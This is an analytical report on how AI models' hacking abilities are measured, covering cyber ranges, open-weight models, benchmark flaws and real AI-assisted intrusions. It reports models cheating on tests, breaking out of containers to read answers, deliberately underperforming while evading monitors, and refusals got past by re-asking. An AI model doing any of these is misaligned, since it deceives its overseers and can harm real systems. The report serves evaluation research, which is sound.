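AISI spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time they tried.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
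|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had needed five months to build the network, and some news reports compared that with the model's five hours, although building a network is a different task from breaking into one.

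Both Astra models solved every run they finished, so their success rates don't show which is better. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time and about 40% of the money that the other model did. Evaluators who record only whether an agent succeeds would have missed this improvement, which matters to anyone estimating how many networks an attacker could afford to try.

Sol had been the best model on The Last Ones, but it never solved Zero Energy. A model that does well on a weakly defended network with a planted route may therefore be unable to break into a better-protected one. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder but can't say by how much.

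According to Thesis9, AISI says both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", forming theories about the network, testing them and building their own tools. AISI hadn't seen a model do this in its ranges before. Their research probably explains why the lack of a planted route didn't stop the models.

The test was easier than a real attack on a similar company, partly because AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that an ordinary customer would face.

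Second, a configuration mistake gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after breaking in. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a well-designed network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

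Third, the range had automatic security controls but no security team to notice the attack and respond. A 15-hour run would give a real team a lot of time to do both. The results don't show whether the models could have stayed hidden or kept their access once someone was looking for them.

The effect of other features is harder to judge. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. The agents also had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download tools. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may be able to do more than this one range requires.

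It is also unclear how far these results extend to the best-protected systems. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but recorded no successful attacks on targets that Irregular considered fully hardened. This is compatible with AISI's result, because the two organisations used different targets and may well have defined "hardened" differently.

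### Models that anyone can download

The strongest models in these tests are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's own service. This lets the developer monitor use, block dangerous requests and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer can't monitor how people use their copies or take them back, and users can often easily undo the model's refusal training.

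It therefore matters how long an ability takes to spread from closed models to open ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models from Anthropic.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on 70 single tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
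| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concludes that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap was wider on the range than on single tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble maintaining a long plan. AISI also treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has many single tasks but only a few ranges.

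The open-weight models' safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past these refusals just by asking again a few times.

Weaker models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore afford many more attempts, which partly makes up for the model's lack of skill.

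Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights later that month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together before the weights were due out. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack networks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
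|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model ran its own code (of 41) | – | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, because the benchmark gives credit for the lower levels. ExploitBench therefore remains useful for comparing open-weight models, even though Astra has reached the top of it.

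Kimi K3 was further behind on some tests than on others. It finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, a shorter gap than AISI had found for GLM-5.2. But it succeeded only once in ten attempts, which is weak evidence about how reliably it could repeat the attack. Mythos Preview had also taken over V8 with 18 of the 41 flaws in a study from May, and Kimi K3 couldn't do so with any of them.

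Criminals already use models of this kind. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The agency said their costs had fallen largely because they could combine widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

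OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects open models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Both dates depend on the lag staying about the same. AISI based its estimate on open-weight models that had caught up with closed models from February or earlier, and it cautions that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will also match the much larger jump that began in April.

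## What makes a measured ability too high or too low?

A score on a hacking test is too high if the agent gets credit for a skill it didn't use, perhaps because it found the answer online. It is too low if something other than a lack of skill stopped the agent, such as a missing file. A score that is too low is usually more dangerous, because the developer may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. But inflated scores do harm too, since a security team might rely on an agent to find flaws it can't find.

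### Answers from memory or the internet

A test score can overstate a model's ability if the model remembers a solution from its training data. An agent with internet access can also look up a solution during the test, even if the task is newer than the model. CAISI found o3 and GPT-5 downloading walkthroughs of Cybench tasks and picking out the hidden text. Agents also found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs succeeded through cheating.

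In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that they passed by cheating in about 15% of all runs, some fifty times CAISI's figure. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes. Part of the difference from CAISI's figure may be that newer models are better at looking up answers. CAISI searched older logs, in which only its more recent and capable models had succeeded that way.

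Benchmarks also become less accurate as they age. Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate this with BrokenBench, an imaginary benchmark released in 2024 and built from flaws in real open-source programs. By 2026, most of the flaws have public fixes and write-ups, so a model trained that year scores higher partly from memory. The benchmark also lacks the kinds of flaw that have become common since its release. They suspect that training on the format of security tests may raise scores too, even if the tasks themselves weren't in the training data.

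One way to check whether memorization has raised a model's score is to score recent tasks separately. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a set of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers had exploited. To test Opus 4.5, the researchers selected 20 that were exploited only after the model's training data ended, and the model successfully exploited 13 of them. It couldn't have remembered those attacks, so this is good evidence of skill, although the sample is small.

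### Fooling the grader

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit 40 known flaws in web applications. In some tasks the agent has to extract data from a database that doesn't display its answers. An attacker can do this by telling the database to pause if a guess is right and timing the reply. The original grader only checked the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command where the database would never run it. In other tasks the agent had to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server, but some agents contacted the server directly.

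*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes how they fixed both faults using a checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Success rates fell by up to 32.5% once agents had to hand over actual data, and by up to 10% once the server accepted traffic only from the application.

Readers therefore need to know which version of a benchmark produced a score. *CyberEvolver* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on the original CVE-Bench, using 34 of the 40 tasks. The two faults affected at most 12 tasks. If the model passed all 12 only by cheating, counting them as failures would still leave a score of about 55%, far above the 10% that the best agents scored in 2025. Most of the improvement is probably real, but the 90% is not directly comparable with scores on the corrected version.

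Partial credit can cause similar problems. *CyberChainBench* (2026), another test on smart contracts, at first gave agents 0.3 points for an attack program that compiled, so some agents submitted empty programs. In the repair tasks, agents blocked the attack by making the contract reject every caller. The benchmark no longer gives points for compiling, and it now counts a repair only if all the contract's past legitimate transactions still work.

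BrokenBench's grader wrongly gives an agent credit when the agent's own testing tool crashes. CyberGym avoids this by running the agent's input on both the flawed program and a repaired copy. The agent gets credit only if the input crashes the flawed version and runs cleanly on the repaired one, so a bug in the agent's own code doesn't count.

### When cheating takes skill

In another BrokenBench example, the agent discovers that its container (the isolated environment it runs in) can control the host computer. It uses that control to start a second container with more privileges, reads the stored answers and gets a perfect score. The score doesn't measure skill at analysing programs, because the agent hasn't analysed any, but breaking out of a container is itself a serious attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that in security tests, cheating and competence come from the same ability.

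It is hard to decide what to count as a success when an agent exploits a different flaw from the one it was given. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 known flaws and asked them to turn each into an attack that captured a hidden flag. Agents often captured the flag through a different flaw, usually a more powerful one they had noticed nearby.

| Model | Captured the flag | Used the intended flaw |
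|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 (25%) | 157 (17%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 (23%) | 120 (13%) |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for an engineer who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is. The middle column also matters to someone worried about attackers, because a criminal can use any flaw that works. The choice of column also affects the comparison between models. Mythos Preview is ahead by 8% on flags but by 31% on intended flaws.

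METR (2026) had a more extreme version of this problem when it estimated the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

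An attempt to cheat doesn't always inflate a model's score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But AISI reads the transcripts behind its published capability results and, as far as it knows, hasn't missed any cheating in them.

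### Too little time, poor tools and early exits

Scores come out too low when evaluators stop a test too soon. AISI found this when it gave agents larger token budgets on its ranges, and ExploitGym's two-hour limit had a similar effect. Yan notes that Mythos Preview's total rose from 157 to 204 with a six-hour limit. Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about half an hour, so the shorter limit hid much of the gap between the two models.

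The harness can matter even more. Yan describes a test on 40 simulated networks in which Claude Sonnet 4 captured important data from three with the best existing harness and from 37 with a new one. The new harness let the model plan in broad actions, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, while specialised agents worked out the exact commands. An evaluator with only the old harness would have concluded that the model was nearly harmless on such networks.

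A model can score lower with its developer's own harness than with an independent one. In *CVE-Factory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 42.3% of a set of real flaws with an independent harness called Terminus-2, but only 27.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Some agents stop before they run out of time. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues recorded 36 refusals from GPT-5.4 even though they had switched off the filters around the model. Opus 4.7 exploited seven flaws and the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15, largely because the newer model often decided early that a flaw was impossible to exploit. Some of those decisions may have been right, since Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task. Across all runs, the agents exploited 239 flaws, and some of the other 659 may be impossible to exploit.

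### Lessons from the joint testing exercise

Much of what government institutes learned from a joint exercise on testing agents was about broken tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's cyber strand, which AISI led. The institutes ran two unnamed open models ten times on each task in Cybench and in InterCode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks, and then varied one setting at a time.

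The instructions for one InterCode task gave the name of a file the agent needed as "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually called "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent's machine couldn't reach a file on the internet, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The faults probably lowered both models' scores, though they didn't cause all of these failures, since the tasks could still be solved in other ways.

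The exercise also showed that hitting a limit doesn't prove the limit was too low. One model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Doubling the limit hardly helped, because the model kept returning to plans that had already failed. The stronger models AISI tested did benefit from extra tokens on its cyber ranges, so evaluators have to check whether a higher limit helps each model.

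When the institutes took away the tool for running Python programs, the agents usually found another way to run them, and success rates changed little. But on InterCode, one model used 13 times as many tokens and the other used 120 times as many. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the models. As the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, that model tried far more varied actions, but its average score on InterCode fell by 39%.

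Seah and colleagues recommend trying out settings on a few tasks first, setting the token limit beyond the point where more tokens help, and checking that agents have what they need to solve every task. The advice seems sound, but the numbers may not apply to current models, because the two models they tested solved about a tenth of Cybench or less, while Anthropic has reported scores near 100% for Opus 4.6.

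### Holding back on purpose

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (January 2026) reported that AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had not yet found evidence that they did so spontaneously.

More worrying evidence came in November. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This shows that a leading model has held back in security work, but not that Astra did so on the tests that measure its hacking ability. Astra did as well as it could on ExploitBench and Zero Energy, so it can't have held back much on those. It could have held back more on harder exploit tests, where its scores were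 lower.

To detect models that underperform on purpose, researchers have tried a test that psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of ten or lower would happen by chance only about once in 7,300 tests, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer, so the test can miss them. The test also wouldn't work for most hacking tasks, because an agent that guesses will almost never find a hidden flag, and a score of zero therefore wouldn't suggest deliberate failure.

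Other researchers train models to sandbag to check whether detectors work. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some trained to underperform and others meant as decoys, and a second team had to identify the sandbaggers. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) describes a harder test, where the sandbagging is adapted to evade the detector. The researchers trained open models to do badly on maths problems when a marker signalled a test. Because they had trained the models themselves, they could confirm that the hidden ability was still there. A detector that catches ordinary sandbagging may still miss a model that has learned to evade it, so finding no sandbagging is weak evidence that a model isn't doing it unless the detector has passed a test like this.

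### Differences between runs and versions

The same agent often solves a task on one attempt and fails on the next. In the joint exercise, this happened on 49% of the InterCode tasks for one model and 57% for the other. Both a single run of each task and an average can therefore be misleading.

Suppose one agent always solves the same half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50% on a single attempt. With four independent attempts per task, the first agent still solves 50%, but the second solves about 94%. Attackers can usually retry, so the second agent may be much more useful to them. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of finding and repairing flaws, shows a smaller difference of this kind. Its leading agents scored within three percentage points of each other on a single attempt, but some gained more from retries than others.

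Developers also save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they continue training it. A result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next. The two versions of Mythos Preview, for example, got different results on AISI's ranges, so a reader can't tell from the model's name alone which result applies.

A test report should state the exact version of the model tested and whether customers will get that version. It should name the version of the benchmark and any tasks left out, and describe the harness, the tools, the internet access, the safeguards and the token or time limit. It should also give the number of attempts and the result of each, and explain how the evaluators looked for cheating and how they counted any they found.

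### What the remedies cost

Outsiders can't check private tasks like Irregular's, and new tasks take a lot of work to build. Yan reports that each CVE-Bench task took 5 to 24 hours, so replacing all 40 would take 200 to 960 hours. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping some tasks fixed, so that scores remain comparable over time, and regularly adding new ones. Generating new secret text for each run, as CVE-Bench now does, takes less work. This stops a model from reciting the old text, though the model may still remember how to find the text.

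Evaluators can also plant canary strings, which are random pieces of text, in places where an honest agent has no reason to look. If one appears in an agent's output, the agent has looked where it shouldn't have, and its score can't be trusted. Canaries take almost no effort to add, but they only reveal cheating that involves the places where evaluators put them.

Cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up answers, but it also prevents legitimate work such as installing software and reading documentation, which may make scores too low. CAISI now allows its cyber agents to install packages and visit approved sites. However, approved sites can still contain answers. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* describes a test that allowed access to GitHub, where Kimi K3 found the published solution.

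Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Under Kouremetis's strictest instructions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more under some of the instructions than without them. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, which could be more dangerous.

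Someone therefore has to read the transcripts. Asking the model isn't reliable, because the models AISI questioned described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using several AI reviewers, giving them the intended solution, and having people check what they flag. AI review can work well. In a check of whether the agent had used the intended flaw in 58 ExploitGym runs, one AI judge agreed with human experts on all 58 and another agreed on 56.

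Checking transcripts for cheating can take an enormous amount of reading. After Claude models got into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and later found it had missed a set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to 481 million, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million. Fewer detections in future won't necessarily mean less cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat, but METR had warned in June that such an improvement might mean models had learned to evade detection.

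Checking that a task is solvable usually requires a working solution, which may be very hard to write and could leak. Repeated runs also cost more. In the joint exercise, most of the gain in certainty came from the first five attempts, so running ten may not be worth the money. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that an agent built to cheat got full marks on six of eight major AI benchmarks without solving a task. Evaluators can look for such flaws by attacking their own benchmark before using it. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest giving an agent a budget of, say, $10,000 to try to cheat, and treating the benchmark as secure enough if it fails.

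### Scoring safe conduct separately

Even an accurate score for technical success doesn't show whether an agent did damage during the test. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project by Ho, proposes scoring damage separately. Four models each had 30 minutes to look for flaws in a business website and in a simulated water-treatment plant. One score counted the flaws they found. Another measured availability, the share of regular checks in which the system still worked normally. A third fell as the agent caused more harm, such as by exposing personal data or changing the plant's settings unsafely.

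Claude Haiku found eight of the ten flaws in the water plant, the most of any model, but the plant passed only 17% of its checks during the test. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini kept the website running and found eight of its 11 flaws, but exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. The other two models caused none of these harms but found almost no flaws. They would therefore rank below the first two on a benchmark that counted only flaws found, and above them on one that counted only harm.

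These results include only one run for each model and system, which is too few to rank the models. The weights are also debatable. Claude Haiku's unsafe change to the water plant lowered its harm score only to 0.61, compared with 0.69 for models that made no such change. A plant operator would probably want a much larger penalty.

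## How well do sandbox results predict attacks on real organisations?

Results from a cyber range predict a company's risk only to the extent that the range resembles its network. Most ranges lack defences such as security staff, who would slow an attacker down, and weaknesses such as employees who might open a malicious email. A model that succeeds in 60% of range attempts could therefore do much worse against a real company, or occasionally better.

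### How ranges differ from real networks

The AI Security Institute considers its own ranges easier targets than real networks, partly because they had no active defenders. The table lists this difference and several others. "Overstates" means the range probably makes a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice.

| Condition | In most ranges | In a real organisation | Likely effect on the result |
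|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Nobody responds | Staff and software may respond | Overstates |
| Alerts | They cost the agent nothing | One alert can end the attack | Overstates |
| Weaknesses | The designers planted a route | There may be no route within reach | Overstates |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Outside it | Overstates |
| Size and clutter | Tens of machines | Often thousands, some of them forgotten | Could go either way |
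| Internet access | Little or none | Attackers can look things up and download tools | Understates |
| People | None to deceive | Employees, suppliers and help desks | Understates |

A real network's size could make it harder or easier to attack than a sandbox. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) criticises benchmarks whose targets run only one vulnerable service, and agents that need a hint about where to start. An agent on a real network could waste hours on harmless leads, but each old server that nobody has updated is another possible way in.

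The last row may matter more than the missing defenders. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) cites Verizon's annual study of breaches, in which 31% of recent breaches began with an exploited software flaw. The other 69% began in ways that included phishing and stolen passwords. CrowdStrike sells defences against all of these, but it did not produce the figures. A range with no people in it leaves out many of these routes, although models can attempt them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a model that tried to manipulate a real programmer.

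### What active defenders change

Researchers can measure the effect of defenders by running the same attack with and without them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison with AI agents on both sides. The defending agent tightened security settings, watched for intruders and tried to shut them out during the attack.

On two simulated networks, with six and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the best defensive set-up. On a military intelligence range, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. The defender helped less on a company network, where the attacker took over 45% fewer machines and progressed at about a third of the speed.

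With a weaker defending model, alias2-mini, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines on the company network, the same as with no defender. The weaker model noticed the attacker ten times faster than the stronger one had, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The result depends heavily on how good the defender is, so simply adding one doesn't make a range realistic.

A follow-up paper, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), reports 20 attacks by Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to imitate five known hacking groups. The defending agent always had a 30-minute head start. All ten attacks on a company network succeeded, and all ten on a military network failed or ended in stalemate. In eight of the ten successes, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the defenders' tool for managing machines, and used it to send commands.

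It is less clear that the defenders saved the military network. The attacker had only about five and a half hours, whereas an unopposed AI attacker had earlier needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military range from the same provider. Balassone and colleagues argue that the attackers had stopped trying new approaches and were repeating the same scans well before the end. A shortage of time is therefore a less likely explanation for their failure, though a patient criminal could come back with a new approach. All ten runs also used the same network, so they are weak evidence of how other well-protected networks would fare.

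Most of the researchers on both studies work at Alias Robotics, which develops security agents, including alias2-mini, and so has a commercial interest in the idea that AI can defend networks. The defenders in the studies also differed from a human security team, which may take hours to read an alert but may also have spent years learning what normal activity on its network looks like.

Other tests with defences give mixed results. The consulting firm Booz Allen used network and security logs, not the models' own claims, to score how far models got through a defended Windows network. Only Claude Mythos reached full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The firm had deliberately given the models no supporting software, and the article's headline indicates that adding some erased the ranking.

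In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) found that the agent often failed in a Windows lab whose machines ran protection software. They attribute these failures more to badly formed commands, an unstable test environment and mistakes with passwords than to the protection software. In one of their two scenarios, the agent's first task was to switch off the antivirus from a machine where an administrator was already logged in. A test like this does not measure how well the antivirus would stop an intruder without administrator rights.

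### Agents and professionals on a live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared AI agents with ten paid professionals on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines and no planted flaws. The researchers scored ten hours of work by each professional and by each version of ARTEMIS, their own harness, in which a supervising model gives tasks to several agents at once. The AI agents other than ARTEMIS stopped before ten hours.

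Each valid finding earned points for its technical complexity and its severity:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (TC_i + W_i)$$

The severity weight $W_i$ runs from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. The complexity score $TC_i$ adds the difficulty of finding the flaw to the difficulty of exploiting it. If a participant only confirmed the flaw, the score instead subtracts a fifth of the exploitation difficulty. A critical flaw with both difficulties at 5 would earn 18 points if exploited (8 + 5 + 5) and 12 if only confirmed (8 + 5 − 1).

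| Participant | Place out of 15 | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The last three rows use the same model, GPT-5. On the Cybench puzzles, it had scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, and Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. On the real network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as CyAgent. The puzzle scores gave no reason to expect this difference. Each system had only one scored run, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the agents also behaved differently. CyAgent declared itself finished in under two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS kept going.

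The live network also contained obstacles that a simplified test range might lack. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface, reported some minor faults and moved on. The professionals gave up on an old server whose encryption modern browsers rejected, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

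The study's network was realistically large and cluttered, but its defence was not realistic, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The scoring also rewarded difficult exploits, whereas an easy one would be enough for a thief. The models date from 2025, so second place out of 15 probably understates what current models could do on the same network.

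*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three deliberately vulnerable web applications, not on real organisations' systems. Its contribution is a scoring method that checks an agent's reports against a list of 108 flaws confirmed by experts, rather than checking whether the agent reached one goal. One application contained 20 flaws but came from a benchmark with a single flag to capture, so an agent could get full marks on the original test while missing most of the flaws.

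No combination of model and harness found every flaw in one run. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a harness called Strix, three runs together found nearly twice the share of flaws that an average single run found, without many more false reports. When the same model ran in another harness, PentAGI, false reports accumulated across runs. Attackers can run an agent as often as they can afford, so a range score based on single runs may understate what they would find, especially with a harness like Strix.

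### Benchmark gains and real software

If benchmarks predict real-world ability, a model with a much higher score should also do better on software that people use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked this for Mythos Preview. The model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) on an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly about writing exploits.

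Evidence from real software was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after companies got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily inspected program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

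Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them is uncertain. A range score can therefore imply different risks for different companies. A model that writes better exploits helps an attacker a lot against a company with many unpatched flaws, and less against one whose software other tools have already searched thoroughly.

### How much a model helps a person

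All of these tests measure an agent working mostly alone. Many real attackers will use a model as an assistant, choosing the target themselves and stepping in when it gets stuck. Uplift trials are controlled trials of this kind of help.

Meta ran a study in 2024 as part of *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, with 62 volunteers from its staff, half of them experts in attacking systems and half novices. They first attempted a hacking exercise with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither the experts nor the novices completed significantly more of the attack with the model. Everyone did the unassisted exercise first, so practice should, if anything, have made the model look more useful than it was.

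With 31 people at each skill level, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a trial with separate groups, where a share $p_1$ succeed without the model and $p_2$ with it, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

$$n \approx 7.84\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

A study would need about 80 people in each group to detect a rise from 20% to 40%. Meta compared the same people with and without the model, which usually requires fewer participants, but 31 is still a small sample. Llama 3 is also far weaker than current models, so the result is poor evidence of how much help a novice could get today.

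The same model can rate differently on uplift and autonomy. An agent that always gets stuck at step 12 of 32 scores zero for completed attacks, but it could be very useful to an expert who can do step 12 by hand. A novice may gain nothing, because they would get stuck there too. A fully autonomous agent could give a novice the abilities of an expert but add little for an expert except speed.

Two of the studies above contain hints that expertise still adds a lot. ARTEMIS initially missed four flaws that the professionals had found, but it found each at least once when the researchers narrowed the search or gave it clues. In Mamun and colleagues' lab, agents completed more tasks when an expert wrote the plan than when they planned for themselves. Neither study was an uplift trial, since neither measured what the experts could have done without the agent.

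### Documented attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The company estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Claude sometimes listed passwords that didn't work, or labelled public information as secret. The campaign is one of the few real cases with a known number of targets, and it suggests a much lower success rate than the best agents now achieve in ranges. But the model was older than those agents, and the targets included large companies and government agencies.

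Balassone and colleagues also cite a report in which Google's threat analysts identified at least five families of malware that use language models to write or disguise code during an attack. The same report describes the first documented zero-day exploit developed with AI.

Reports like these show that attackers use AI and how they use it, but not how often AI-assisted attacks succeed. A developer sees only the misuse of its own models that its monitoring catches, so it misses attackers who run downloaded models on their own computers. Victims of a successful attack may never learn that the attacker used AI.

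A case from October 2026 is better documented because the attackers announced it themselves. Cathedral, a security startup, told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays reporting by The Washington Post, says the agents exploited flaws in third-party administrative and sales software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, which Anthropic uses for internal chat.

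Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said the agents had reached only a limited set of information in its IT, sales and human resources systems, and that model weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were safe. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security.

The two companies agree on the facts that matter most for judging ranges. The agents started outside, nobody had planted a flaw for them, and the target was a wealthy technology company with working defences. Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access that same day. The defenders may well have limited the damage, but they didn't stop the agents from reaching salaries and internal messages.

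A range that simulates only a company's own machines would miss this route, because it would leave out the company's suppliers' software. But we can't calculate a success rate from Cathedral's success without knowing how many organisations its agents tried to attack and how much its staff helped them.

### Do ranges overstate or understate the danger?

People who think ranges overstate the danger can point to the defended ranges, where an active defender cut the attacker's success rate to between 0% and 55%. They can also note that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which could already take over a simulated company network. Even Zero Energy had no security team and let the agents start inside the network.

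Others think ranges understate the danger, because real attackers have more time, better tools and a choice of targets. The choice of targets may be the most important. If defenders reduce an attack's chance of success from 60% to 2%, a company facing one such attack can feel fairly safe, but a gang that runs the attack against 200 similar companies can expect four successes. If the attempts are independent, the gang has a 98% chance of at least one success ($1-0.98^{200}$). All 200 attempts would cost about $34,000 at $168 each, the median cost of solving Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra.

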